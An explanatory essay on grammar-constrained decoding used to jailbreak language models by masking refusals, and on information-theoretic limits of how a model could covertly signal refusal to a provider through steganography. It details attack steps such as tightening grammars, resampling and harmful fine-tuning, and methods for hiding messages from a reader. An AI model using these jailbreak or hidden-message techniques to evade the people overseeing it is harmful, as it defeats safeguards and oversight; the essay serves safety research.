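# Can an AI model signal refusal when an attacker controls its output format?

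## How an attacker can make a refusal impossible to write

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers train these models to decline harmful requests, usually with a sentence such as "I cannot help with that." Much of the software that runs the models also supports constrained decoding, which forces every output to fit a set of formal rules called the output grammar. Programmers rely on constrained decoding because a database or a compiler cannot read an answer with a missing bracket.

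Suppose someone asks for malware and sets the output grammar to Python's. Without the grammar, the model would answer "I cannot help with that." That sentence is not valid Python, so the software blocks it and the model has to write a program instead. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (Zhang, Lu and Li, 2026) reports that ten models tested this way produced harmful code far more often than without the grammar. Here and below, "the attacker" means the person who sets the output grammar, reads the output and wants the harmful answer. What the model can still do against the attacker depends on which strings the grammar allows and who else can read them.

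### Tokens and output grammars

A token is a short string of characters, such as a common word, a fragment of a rarer one, a bracket or a few spaces. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. To choose the next one, the model computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the results. The software draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process on the longer text until it draws an end marker. Some systems always take the most probable token instead (greedy decoding). Others raise the temperature, a setting that flattens the probabilities and gives unlikely tokens a better chance.

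An output grammar defines a set of permitted strings, which can be tiny or enormous. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) gives the example of a template in JSON, a common data format, with a single field named "value" that must hold a number. This template permits `{"value": 7}` but not `{"value": "sorry"}`. Python's grammar permits vastly more strings. Both grammars restrict only form, so Python's permits a program that steals passwords as well as one that sorts a list.

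### Masking, step by step

Constrained decoding applies to every token. A parser tracks the text so far and determines which tokens may come next. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) defines a token as valid if the text, with that token added, can still be completed into a permitted string. The set of valid tokens changes as the text grows, so the software has to recompute it after each token. In OpenAI's template, for example, an opening brace is valid at the start but not after `{"val`.

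The software then sets the probability of every invalid token to zero, which engineers call masking, and scales up the remaining probabilities until they sum to one, which they call renormalising. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_{<t}$ for the tokens so far, $P$ for the model's own probabilities and $A_t$ for the set of valid tokens at step $t$. The rule, as Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026), in *GrammarRL*, give it in slightly different notation, is

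$$P_G(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \cdot \mathbb{1}[y_t \in A_t]}{\sum_{v \in A_t} P(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. Here is the rule at work on the first token of a reply to a request for malware, with a vocabulary of only three tokens and a Python grammar:

| Token | Model's probability | After masking | After renormalising |
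|---|---|---|---|
| "I cannot" | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| "import" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| "def" | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.20 |

The mask reduces the refusal's probability from 95% to zero. Two ordinary ways to begin a Python program, which together had 5%, now share 100%. More refusal training of the same kind would not help. Even if it raised the refusal's initial probability to 99.9%, the mask would still reduce it to zero and scale the remaining 0.1% up to 100%.

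A figure like 95% is realistic. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat, an openly available model from Meta, began its responses to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases.

The software applies the mask only after the model has computed its scores. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the mask changes neither the prompt nor the model. The model therefore has no direct information that a grammar is in force, though it can infer this from the tokens already generated or from the prompt, if the prompt describes the format. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Structured outputs*, the company's service automatically adds a description of the required format to the prompt. An attacker who runs the software themselves can leave such a description out.

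Real vocabularies usually have separate tokens for "I" and "cannot". Because "I" is a legal variable name in Python, a mask lets it through at its full probability and blocks only the next word, which leaves the model committed to a program that begins with a variable named I. Masking token by token therefore does not produce the program the model would have written if it had been writing a program from the start. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference in *The Parser Already Knows* with a toy model that writes five binary digits, each 0 or 1 with equal chance. Their grammar permits 00000 and every string that starts with 1, which makes 17 strings. If the model ran freely and only the permitted strings were kept, 00000 would make up one in 17 of them. Under masking it comes up half the time, because the model still starts with 0 half the time and the mask then allows only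 zeros.

*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that the two procedures agree at a given step exactly when every valid token has the same chance of leading to a permitted ending. A model that is about to refuse in English is far from meeting that condition. Tuccio and colleagues describe a related weakness. Once the mask has removed the tokens the model rated most likely, only unlikely ones remain, and good and bad continuations differ little in probability.

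### Entropy and divergence

How much choice does a grammar leave, and how visible is it when a model uses that choice in an unusual way? Information theory has a measure for each. Entropy is the average uncertainty of a random choice, in bits:

$$H(P) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A fair choice among 8 options has an entropy of 3 bits, the same as three fair coin tosses. A lopsided choice among the same number of options has less. The three-token distribution in the table has about 0.32 bits before masking, since the outcome is almost certain, and about 0.72 bits afterwards. So masking out a near-certain option can increase the uncertainty. A model choosing freely among eight equally plausible variable names could communicate 3 bits to a reader who knows what each name stands for.

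Divergence (in full, Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

A coin that lands heads 60% of the time diverges from a fair coin by 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.5), or about 0.029 bits. This is the average evidence per toss that the coin is biased, where one bit of evidence doubles the odds. An observer would need about 34 tosses, on average, to collect one bit. The order of the two distributions matters. If $P$ sometimes produces an outcome to which $Q$ gives zero probability, the divergence of $P$ from $Q$ is infinite, and seeing that outcome once rules out $Q$. In the table, the masked distribution diverges from the original by log₂(20), or about 4.3 bits. The divergence of the original from the masked distribution is infinite, because only the original can produce refusals.

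Qi and colleagues used divergence to find where in a reply safety training had its effect. On harmful answers, they compared Llama and Gemma chat models, token by token, with the same models before safety training. The divergence was much higher in the first few tokens than later. When they supplied the opening tokens of a harmful answer and let the chat models continue, the share of harmful outputs rose from near zero to over 50%. Those models date from 2023 and 2024, but Howard, Su and colleagues, who also worked with newer small models in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), could still typically recognise a refusal from its first few tokens. A code grammar removes those opening words, which partly explains why such a crude method works.

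### Three aims that an ordinary refusal combines

"I cannot help with that" informs the person who asked. It also leaves a record that the model's provider might notice, and it withholds the harmful content. Under an output grammar these come apart, and it helps to treat them as separate aims. (An aim here is just an outcome that a developer could train a model to bring about.)

A model can tell the attacker that it refuses only if the grammar permits a string that the attacker would understand as a refusal. In standard Python, the model can use a comment, which is any text after a # sign on a line. The computer ignores comments, so `# I cannot help with that` is a valid program. The attacker can block this kind of refusal by using a grammar that doesn't allow comments.

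An outside reader is anyone other than the attacker who might see the output and act on it, such as the provider. To be alerted, that reader has to receive the text and recognise the signal in it. The attacker reads the same text, so they will probably also notice any signal that is plain to the provider.

A model can withhold harmful content even if nobody recognizes the refusal. Zhang and colleagues train models to respond with harmless code unrelated to the request, which they call honeypot code, when the output can only be code. Someone who asked for ransomware and received a working sorting routine has no ransomware, whether or not they understand why. A model could also alert the provider without withholding the content, for example by writing functioning malware with a hidden flag.

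### Four degrees of attacker control

In 2023, constrained decoding required direct access to a model's token probabilities, so *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) ruled out using it on hosted services such as OpenAI's. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since built it into their services. According to *ExtractBench* (2026), each accepts part of JSON Schema, a standard for data templates. Anthropic's feature accepts only these templates, while OpenAI also lets users attach their own grammar to a request, according to its current developer guide, *Function calling*. Both companies also provide a way for the model to refuse outside the template. How much this helps an attacker depends on what else the attacker can do.

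The weakest attacker sets the grammar once, before seeing any output. An off-the-shelf Python grammar is enough for the attack, but it wasn't designed to suppress refusals and still allows comments, text strings and empty programs.

An attacker who can revise the grammar after reading the outputs can close those gaps one at a time. Zhang and colleagues noticed that two OpenAI models, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, often answered with `pass`, a Python statement that does nothing. They wrote a tighter grammar without `pass`, and the attack succeeded more often. Tightening a grammar is quick. When OpenAI introduced its templates in 2024, a typical new one took under ten seconds to process. It also doesn't look suspicious in itself, since OpenAI's guide advises developers to "tighten the grammar" when a model's output becomes long or repetitive.

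Even without a grammar, an attacker can discard unwanted outputs and ask again until something useful appears. If each attempt has a 5% chance of not being a refusal, the first non-refusal takes 20 attempts on average. Howard and colleagues measured something close to this on seven models. They took prompts that each model refused under greedy decoding and drew ten replies at a temperature of 2.0, a very high setting. For between 14.5% and 38.2% of the prompts, depending on the model, at least one of the ten was a coherent reply that did not refuse, though it was not necessarily harmful. An attacker who discards outputs can also apply tests that no grammar can express, such as running a generated program to see if it works. But discarding only selects among outputs the model already produces, so it would fail against a model that gave a useless answer every time.

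No provider is involved when an attacker runs a model on their own machine. Zhang and colleagues note that, once someone else runs a model, its developer cannot control how that person configures it. The attacker can see every probability, set the temperature, repeat any run and decide whether anyone else reads the output. They can also retrain the model. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and after six small updates the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9%. An output grammar is therefore only one of the attacker's options, though it probably takes the least work.

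## Theory: counting the bits a grammar leaves free

A model cannot write "sorry" in OpenAI's number-only template, but it can write 1915181825, which spells the word if each pair of digits gives a letter's place in the alphabet. A reader who didn't know the code would see only a large number. What a model can express under a grammar therefore depends on how many different outputs the grammar permits and on whether anyone knows what a given output means.

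### A form with 98 free bits

Suppose the attacker's output grammar is a form with three fields: a yes/no answer, a choice among eight categories, and a note of exactly 20 lowercase letters without spaces. The grammar permits 2 × 8 × 26²⁰ different outputs, about 3.2 × 10²⁹. The base-2 logarithm of that number is the most information, in bits, that the choice of one output can convey:

$$\log_2 2 + \log_2 8 + 20 \log_2 26 \approx 1 + 3 + 94 = 98$$

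Taking the logarithm turns a product into a sum, so each field adds its own number of bits to the total. Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) gives this as a reason for measuring information with logarithms. Shannon wrote that two punched cards should hold twice as much information as one.

Nearly all of the form's bits are in the note. If the attacker removes it, 16 outputs and 4 bits remain. If the attacker also fixes the other two fields in advance, the grammar permits only one output, leaving 0 bits. The model then produces the same text whether it would have complied or refused, and no training can change that, though the attacker also learns nothing from the output.

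The note has room for a plain refusal, since "iwillnothelpwiththis" has exactly 20 letters. But very few of the possible notes are readable. Most look like Shannon's sample of letters and spaces drawn with equal probability, which begins "XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ". To use all 94 bits, a model would have to be ready to write any such string, and its reader would need a rule for decoding it.

### Outputs of unlimited length

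A Python program can be any length, so Python's grammar permits infinitely many strings and the logarithm of their number is useless. The number of bits per symbol is more informative. Shannon calculated a similar rate for the telegraph, where an operator sends dots, dashes, letter spaces and word spaces, each with its own duration, and may not send two spaces in a row. He counted the different signals that fit into a time $T$, took the logarithm, divided by $T$ and let $T$ grow. The result, called the channel's capacity, is 0.539 bits per unit of time for the telegraph. A teletype machine with 32 symbols and no forbidden sequences has a capacity of 5 bits per symbol.

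Characters of text all count as one symbol each, so the length $n$ of a string can take the place of time. If $N(n)$ is the number of permitted strings of length $n$, the capacity is

$$C = \lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{\log_2 N(n)}{n}$$

Counting characters is better than counting tokens because different token sequences can spell the same text, and someone who sees only the text cannot tell them apart. In OpenAI's template, each additional digit of the number adds log₂(10), or about 3.3, bits, so a ten-digit number can carry about 33 bits.

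*Finite state languages* (Chomsky and Miller, 1958) applied Shannon's definition to languages, meaning sets of strings that obey formal rules. Mathematicians often call $C$ the entropy of the language. It differs from the entropy of a model's choice because it doesn't depend on probabilities. The two are related because a random choice among $N$ strings has an entropy of at most $\log_2 N$.

Shannon expected the limit to exist "in most cases of interest", but *Regular Language Distance and Entropy* (Parker, Yancey and Yancey, 2016) points out that it doesn't exist for some very simple languages. If the rules permit only strings of even length, $N(n)$ is zero at every odd $n$ and the ratio never converges. The usual fix is to take the upper limit, which in this example means ignoring the odd lengths. Parker and colleagues prove that this is sound for the finite-state grammars described next,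 because counting all strings up to length $n$, instead of those of length exactly $n$, gives the same capacity through a limit that always exists.

### Grammars with finitely many states

The simplest grammars are those that a machine can check by reading a string from left to right while remembering only which of a fixed number of states it is in. Take the strings of 0s and 1s in which no two 1s are adjacent. The machine needs two states. In state A the next symbol may be either 0 or 1. In state B, which the machine enters after reading a 1, the next symbol must be 0, and the machine then returns to A. A matrix records how many symbols lead from each state (row) to each state (column):

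$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The entry of $M^n$ in row $i$ and column $j$ counts the $n$-step paths from state $i$ to state $j$. The current state and the next symbol determine the next state, so each string follows exactly one path. Counting strings is therefore the same as counting paths from the starting state A, and $N(n)$ is the sum of the top row of $M^n$.

The powers of this matrix grow at a rate set by its largest eigenvalue. (An eigenvalue is a number $\lambda$ for which some nonzero vector $v$ satisfies $Mv = \lambda v$, so that each multiplication by $M$ stretches $v$ by the factor $\lambda$.) For large $n$, $N(n)$ is close to $c\lambda^n$ for some constant $c$, and so

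$$\frac{\log_2 N(n)}{n} \approx \log_2 \lambda + \frac{\log_2 c}{n} \longrightarrow \log_2 \lambda$$

The constant drops out as the strings get longer. The eigenvalues solve $\lambda^2 = \lambda + 1$. The larger one is $(1+\sqrt{5})/2$, about 1.618, and its base-2 logarithm is 0.694, so the rule against adjacent 1s reduces the capacity from 1 bit per symbol to 0.694.

Shannon had already proved a more general theorem, for symbols of unequal duration, which reduces to this calculation when every symbol lasts one unit. Chomsky and Miller made the connection to the largest eigenvalue for languages. Parker and colleagues later made it rigorous, according to Gallot, Lhote and Nguyễn (2025) in *The structure of polynomial growth for tree automata/transducers and MSO set queries*. The method has long been used in practice. Disk drives and other recorders cannot reliably store certain patterns of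 bits, and *Codes for Digital Recorders* (Immink, Siegel and Wolf, 1998) traces the codes that avoid these patterns back to Shannon's paper.

Short permitted strings can be counted directly. A permitted string of length $n$ ends either in 0, after any permitted string of length $n-1$, or in 01, after any permitted string of length $n-2$, so each count is the sum of the previous two. Starting at length 1, the counts are 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34, 55, 89 and, for length 10, 144. The rule therefore eliminates 86% of the 1,024 binary strings of length 10, but choosing among the remaining 144 still gives log₂(144), or about 7.2 bits, which is 72% of the original 10.

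An attacker can tighten the grammar to ban a refusal, but the longer the forbidden pattern, the less capacity the ban removes. Forbidding three adjacent 1s in a binary string leaves 0.879 bits per symbol and forbidding four leaves 0.947, according to the growth rates in Klazar (2008), *Overview of some general results in combinatorial enumeration*. Klazar also reports a theorem of Ceccherini-Silberstein and others that, for a broad class of grammars, forbidding any substring that could previously occur reduces the growth rate. The reduction is usually very small. Suppose the attacker reads "iwillnothelpwiththis" on the form and bans all notes that contain "not". This rules out about one note in a thousand and reduces the note's 94 bits by about 0.0015. The model could then write "thisrequestisharmful", which also has 20 letters. However, the attacker can remove all 94 bits with one edit by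 deleting the note from the form.

### Grammars with nesting

Programming languages and data templates contain brackets that must match at any nesting depth. A machine with a fixed number of states cannot check this, because it can only track nesting up to a limited depth. Context-free grammars can express it because their rules can replace a symbol with a sequence that contains the same symbol. One rule is enough for balanced brackets: a balanced string is either empty, or an opening bracket, a balanced string, a closing bracket and another balanced string.

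The number of strings now comes from an equation instead of a matrix. Define the counting series

$$D(x) = \sum_{n} N(n)\, x^n$$

in which the coefficient of $x^n$ is the number of balanced strings of length $n$. The grammar rule translates directly. The empty string contributes 1. The other case contributes $x^2$ for its two brackets, multiplied by $D(x)$ for the string inside them and by $D(x)$ again for the string that follows. This gives $D = 1 + x^2 D^2$, whose solution is

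$$D(x) = \frac{1 - \sqrt{1 - 4x^2}}{2x^2}$$

The square root is real only while $x$ is at most 1/2, and the series converges only up to that point. A series of this kind converges as long as $x^n$ shrinks faster than $N(n)$ grows. If it stops converging at $x = R$, then $N(n)$ grows roughly like $(1/R)^n$ and the capacity is $-\log_2 R$. For balanced brackets $R$ is 1/2, so the capacity is 1 bit per symbol, the same as for unrestricted binary strings. Werner Kuich developed this method in 1970 for unambiguous context-free grammars, in which each string has only one derivation from the rules. Staiger's *The Entropy of Łukasiewicz-Languages* (2005) reaches the same values for one family of nested languages by more elementary means.

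A full bit per symbol is misleading for short outputs. Only 42 balanced strings of length 10 exist, which makes 5.4 bits, fewer than under the rule against adjacent 1s. Klazar gives the formula for $m$ pairs of brackets, $\frac{1}{m+1}\binom{2m}{m}$, which grows in proportion to $4^m / m^{3/2}$. The $4^m$ is the full bit for each of the $2m$ symbols. The division by $m^{3/2}$ costs about $1.5 \log_2 m$ bits, plus a constant of roughly 0.8. That is a large part of a short string and a negligible part of a long one:

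| Length | Bits with no two adjacent 1s | Bits with balanced brackets |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.2 | 5.4 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 14.0 |
| 100 | 69.7 | 90.7 |
| 1,000 | 694.5 | 985.7 |

The two languages carry almost the same number of bits at 20 symbols, and the bracket language carries more from 22 symbols on. An estimate based on capacity can therefore be far too high for a reply of a few characters, where it is better to count the strings directly, but capacity is a good guide for a program of several hundred lines.

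A loss of this size is common. Klazar describes a theorem of Bell, Burris and Yeats under which many structures built by recursive rules have counts of the form $c\,n^{-3/2} r^n$, where only $c$ and $r$ depend on the structure. Nesting can also reduce the capacity itself. Staiger considers formulas with one variable and one operator, written with the operator first. If the operator takes two arguments, the formulas correspond to balanced brackets with one extra closing bracket, and the capacity is again 1 bit per symbol. If it takes three, about two thirds of the symbols must be variables, and the capacity falls to the entropy of a choice with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, which is 0.918 bits.

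Kuich's condition that the grammar be unambiguous matters because, if some strings have several derivations, the equation counts derivations instead of strings and gives only an upper bound on the capacity. No algorithm can decide for every context-free grammar whether it is ambiguous; Gallot and colleagues note that three proofs of this appeared independently in 1962. Rewriting an ambiguous grammar as an unambiguous one is not always practical. *A Lower Bound on Unambiguous Context Free Grammars via Communication Complexity* (2024) describes languages for which any unambiguous grammar is doubly exponentially larger than a short ambiguous one. This is probably a minor problem for programming languages, since their designers take care to give each program the single reading that a compiler needs.

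If an attacker's grammar is context-free, the number of strings of length $n$ it allows grows either exponentially or no faster than a power of $n$, as Gallot and colleagues recount. If the growth is exponential, the free bits increase in proportion to $n$; otherwise they increase only with the logarithm of $n$, and the capacity is zero.

A grammar with zero capacity can still leave the model some bits. Suppose a grammar fixes every character of the output but permits any number of spaces at the end. It permits at most one string of each length, so its capacity is zero, yet a model that may add between 0 and 255 spaces can choose among 256 outputs, which is 8 bits. The 98-bit form also has zero capacity by Shannon's definition, because it permits no strings beyond a certain length. An attacker who wants to leave the model no choice must reduce the total number of permitted strings to one.

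### Why a free bit is not yet a signal

Shannon defined capacity as the maximum possible rate, and the actual rate may be lower. A model that answers "yes" 99% of the time conveys an average of only 0.08 bits per answer through a yes/no field that could carry 1. If random sampling reverses the intended answer one time in ten, the maximum itself falls to 0.53 bits per use. An attacker who controls the temperature can add this kind of noise, but it also makes the answers they want less reliable.

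Meaning is a separate difficulty, which Shannon deliberately left out. He wrote that the "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem", since the engineer only has to deliver whichever message the sender selects. But they are essential to a refusal. Suppose an attacker asks whether a certain recipe for a poison would work and permits only "yes" or "no". One bit is free, but if the model writes "no", neither the attacker nor an outside reader can tell whether it is refusing or giving its honest opinion of the recipe.

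One bit can separate "refuse" from "comply" only if the model and the reader already agree that one of the two values means refusal. The model must also keep that value out of its ordinary answers. In the yes/no field, this leaves only one value for compliance, so the field can no longer answer the question. Fields with more possible values lose less capacity. If the model reserves one of the form's eight categories for refusal, seven remain for ordinary use, and the field loses about 0.19 of its 3 bits. Reserving one of the 26²⁰ possible notes takes away almost none of the note field's capacity.

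More free bits also help prevent false alarms. If the provider treats the seventh category as a refusal, but the model was never trained to reserve it and uses all eight equally often, one ordinary answer in eight will look like a refusal. If the agreed mark is instead a specific random-looking note of 20 letters, an ordinary note has a negligible chance of matching it. In general, if all outputs are equally likely, a mark of $k$ bits appears by accident once in $2^k$ outputs. Real outputs are not equally likely, so a sensible mark is one that the model would otherwise almost never write.

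English is a shared rule that everybody already knows, so "iwillnothelpwiththis" works without preparation. But the attacker can read it too, and can change the grammar to block it. A developer could instead train a model to answer harmful requests in OpenAI's template with 1915181825 and tell only the provider what the number means. This would work for a while, but an attacker who got the same ten digits in reply to ten different harmful requests could tell that something was wrong without knowing the alphabet code, and could exclude that number from the grammar. A signal that has to escape the attacker's notice must look like an ordinary answer, which limits it to fewer bits than the capacity.

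## Theory: signalling to someone else while the attacker reads everything

A hidden signal is information in an output that only a reader who knows the code can recover. The number 1915181825 is a poor hidden signal because it looks odd and appears every time. Since the 1970s, researchers in computer security and cryptography have looked for better ways to send a message past a hostile reader. Their results put fairly exact limits on what a model could signal to an outside reader.

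### A leaking program and two prisoners

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. The confinement problem is how to stop the program from passing that data to the program's owner. Here the attacker corresponds to the customer, the model to the program, and the outside reader to the program's owner. The main difference is that here the leak is desirable.

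Lampson's list of possible leaks includes files that the owner collects later, patterns of locking and unlocking shared files, and changes in machine load that another program can observe. It also includes the bill, because the owner has to receive a copy and the program can encode data in the amounts. Lampson estimated that restricting the bill's form would reduce this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". A bill of restricted form closely resembles output constrained by a grammar, and the 98-bit form from the previous section is slightly above Lampson's range.

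To eliminate the leak, the customer must determine everything the program puts into a channel, a stricter rule that Lampson called masking. For example, the customer works out the bill in advance, and the service can only accept or reject the job. An attacker who followed this rule would have to write the model's answer themselves, so they would have no reason to ask the model.

In 1983 Gustavus Simmons posed a similar problem about two prisoners who want to plan an escape. The warden carries their letters but reads each one, and may forge letters to deceive them, so the prisoners are allowed to attach a code that proves who wrote a letter. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* explains that if the code has $r$ bits, the prisoners can use some of them for a hidden message and keep the rest as proof. With all 20 bits of a 20-bit code kept as proof, a forger who guesses has about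 one chance in a million of succeeding. If the prisoners use 10 of those bits for the escape plan, the forger's chance rises to about one in a thousand, while the visible letter stays the same.

*Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn) traces the scientific study of steganography to Simmons's problem. Unlike cryptography, which hides what a message says, steganography hides the fact that there is a message. If the model is one prisoner and the outside reader is the other, the attacker is the warden. But the attacker has more power than Simmons's warden, because the attacker also decides what the model is allowed to write and may even run the software that picks the words.

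### Why a slow leak can be enough

In 1985 the US Department of Defense set numerical thresholds for leak rates in the Orange Book, its standard for evaluating secure computers. The chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* classes rates above 100 bits per second as high, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It treats rates below 1 bit per second as acceptable in most settings, since closing such slow channels can slow the computer for legitimate users. It also recommends that a system be able to log use of any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds. The government withdrew the Department of Defense Computer Security Center's *DoD Rainbow Series* (1985), which includes the Orange Book, in 2000.

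Thresholds of this kind suit cases where a spy wants to copy large files. At 1 bit per second, sending a megabyte takes about three months, while sending a single bit that means "refuse" takes one second.

Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, made this objection with an example. Their channel sends one bit per use, but each use takes twice as long as the one before: 1 tick of the clock, then 2, then 4 and so on. After $n$ uses it has sent $n$ bits in $2^n - 1$ ticks, so its long-run capacity is

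$$\lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{n}{2^n - 1} = 0$$

Yet it delivers 4 bits without error in the first 15 ticks. Another of their channels also has zero capacity, but sends 100 bits in the first tick before producing only noise. Moskowitz and Kang proposed also judging a channel by a "small message criterion", which specifies the length of message that may leak, how quickly and how accurately. *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* likewise distinguishes systems that a small, fixed leak would compromise from those that only a sustained leak would compromise.

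A refusal only has to be sent once and takes a few dozen bits, including the extra bits needed to prevent false alarms, so a low channel capacity gives the attacker little protection.

The attacker could try to hide the signal by adding noise, but noise also interferes with the system's normal work. Moskowitz and Kang calculated how much for a database that accepts an update only if every user agrees. One user can leak information by choosing when to veto, so the system might add random vetoes to obscure the pattern. With 15 users who each veto at random 10% of the time, a legitimate update needs about 5 attempts on average. At 30%, it needs about 210. An attacker who scrambles a program to destroy hidden signals has a similar problem, since the program still has to work.

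### When a signal is undetectable

The warden's task is a statistical one. Call the distribution of outputs that the sender would produce if they were hiding nothing the cover distribution, $P_C$, and the distribution of outputs with a signal in them $P_S$. In 1998 Christian Cachin proposed measuring security by the divergence between the two:

$$D(P_C \,\|\, P_S) \le \varepsilon$$

As *Perfectly Secure Steganography* recounts, the signal is perfectly secure if $\varepsilon$ is 0. The two distributions are then identical, so no test can tell them apart, however much computing power the warden has. A small positive $\varepsilon$ gives a weaker guarantee, because divergence adds up over independent outputs. At 0.01 bits per output, a warden who knows both distributions collects about 10 bits of evidence from 1,000 outputs, which is enough to shift the odds by a factor of about a thousand. (Swapping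 the two distributions changes the divergence very little when it is this small.)

Perfect security also limits the length of the message. The previous section counted the strings that a grammar permits, but a sender who must match the cover distribution has to use each string exactly as often as it would normally appear. The reader recovers the message from the output alone, so the message can't contain more information than the output does, and the average information in an output is the entropy of the cover distribution. Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) derive this bound for language models in *A High-Capacity and Secure Disambiguation Algorithm for Neural Linguistic Steganography*, and apply it to the visible text because a reader doesn't see which tokens produced it.

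Take the 98-bit form again. Suppose the model would normally answer "yes" 99% of the time, choose one category 90% of the time and the other seven equally often, and write one of 1,000 equally likely notes. If the three choices are independent, the ceilings are as follows:

| Field | Bits the grammar permits | Entropy of the model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 1 | 0.08 |
| Category | 3 | 0.75 |
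| Note | 94 | 10 |
| Whole form | 98 | 10.8 |

A perfectly secure signal can use only about a ninth of the free bits. Under greedy decoding, the model gives the same answer every time, so the entropy is zero and the signal can use none of them.

### How to reach the ceiling

A sender who knows the cover distribution exactly can come close to this ceiling by using the encrypted message, instead of chance, to choose each word. Suppose the next word in a program is `result` with probability 1/2, `total` with probability 1/4 or `count` with probability 1/4. The sender first encrypts the message so that its bits look like coin tosses. They then write `result` if the next bit is 0, `total` if the next two bits are 10, and `count` if the next two bits are 11. Each word appears exactly as often as it should, and the recipient reverses the rule to recover the encrypted bits. This sends 1.5 bits per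 word on average, which is the entropy of the choice.

To reconstruct the sender's probabilities, the reader needs the same model and prompt, and has to split the text into tokens the way the sender did. Feng and colleagues give the example of "mistrust", which can be one token or two. A wrong guess changes all the probabilities that follow, and the rest of the message is lost. Their method prevents this with a secret key, which lets both sides make the same random choice among token sequences that look identical.

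Hopper and colleagues use a construction that doesn't require either side to know any probabilities. The sender only has to be able to draw samples of ordinary text. The two sides share a secret key and a counter. The key determines a function that labels every possible block of text 0 or 1, and the labels change with each step of the counter. To anyone without the key, they look like coin tosses. To send a 1, the sender proceeds as follows:

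1. Draw a block of ordinary text, such as the next line of a program.
2. If its label is 1, use it.
3. If its label is 0, discard it and draw again, up to a fixed number of times.
4. Advance the counter and go on to the next bit.

The reader applies the same function to each block to recover the labels. They need the key, the counter and the text, but not the prompt. This would help an analyst who finds a suspicious program and doesn't know what the attacker asked for.

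The reason the warden notices nothing is easiest to see when the sender draws at most twice. The first block's label is a coin toss unrelated to the block's content, so keeping or discarding it favours no block over another. The second block is a fresh draw, so the output follows the cover distribution either way. If no single block is likely, the reader gets the right bit about three times in four, and an error-correcting code can repair the rest. By Shannon's formula, a channel with that many errors carries at most 0.19 bits per block, so one reliable bit takes at least five blocks. More draws reduce the errors, but they make rare blocks slightly too common unless every block is improbable.

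Hopper and colleagues require that the most likely block always have a probability below one half. They also prove that this kind of steganography is possible if and only if one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography also assumes that they exist. The guarantee is weaker than Cachin's perfect security because it holds only against a warden with limited computing power.

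They describe the source of samples as the weakest point of their constructions. Their proof needs a source that can be rewound to the same point and sampled again independently. A person writing letters can't do this reliably, but software running a language model easily can.

### The square root law

A sender who doesn't know the cover distribution has to change parts of an existing text or picture, and every change leaves a statistical trace. According to *Information Forensics and Security* (2023), someone using imperfect steganography to send $n$ images must keep the total message length proportional to $\sqrt{n}$, or the warden will catch them with near certainty. Researchers call this the square root law.

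The biased coin from the first section shows where the square root comes from. At 60% heads it diverges from a fair coin by 0.029 bits per toss, and at 55% by 0.0072 bits. Halving the bias divides the divergence by four. In general, a small bias $\delta$ gives a divergence of about $2.9\,\delta^2$ bits per toss. If the sender wants to give the warden no more than one bit of evidence in total, then

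$$n \times 2.9\,\delta^2 \le 1, \quad \text{so} \quad \delta \le \frac{0.59}{\sqrt{n}} \quad \text{and} \quad n\delta \le 0.59\sqrt{n}$$

The last quantity, the number of tosses the sender can alter, is about 6 for 100 tosses and 59 for 10,000. Text 100 times as long therefore carries only about 10 times as many hidden bits.

*Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) proved a law of the same form for radio, where the sender hides a weak transmission in background noise. Altered files can hide somewhat more bits. According to *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016), a sender who changes on the order of $\sqrt{n}$ symbols can hide on the order of $\sqrt{n}\log n$ bits, because a file has no noise. The choice of which symbols to change can then carry information as well. For example, choosing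 10 positions out of 100 can convey about 44 bits.

The law also has experimental support. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) tested four detection methods on messages and files of various sizes, and the results followed the law closely. Ker (2017), in *The square root law of steganography*, calls it a robust guide when used as a rule of thumb.

But the law depends on the sender not knowing the exact distribution of the cover material. Filler, Ker and Fridrich (2009), in *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, note that a perfectly secure system can hide a number of bits proportional to $n$. They doubt that anyone will build one for complex material such as photographs, because nobody knows the exact distribution of photographs. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) attributes the disagreement between the two kinds of result mainly to different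 ideas of what a realistic sender can do.

Text from a language model is unusual in this respect because the software computes the exact probability of every token before it picks one. A sender who controls that software can hide a number of bits proportional to the text's length. The square root law is a safer guide for a model that has to signal through its own scores, because masking comes after scoring and the model therefore disturbs a distribution to which it has only partial access.

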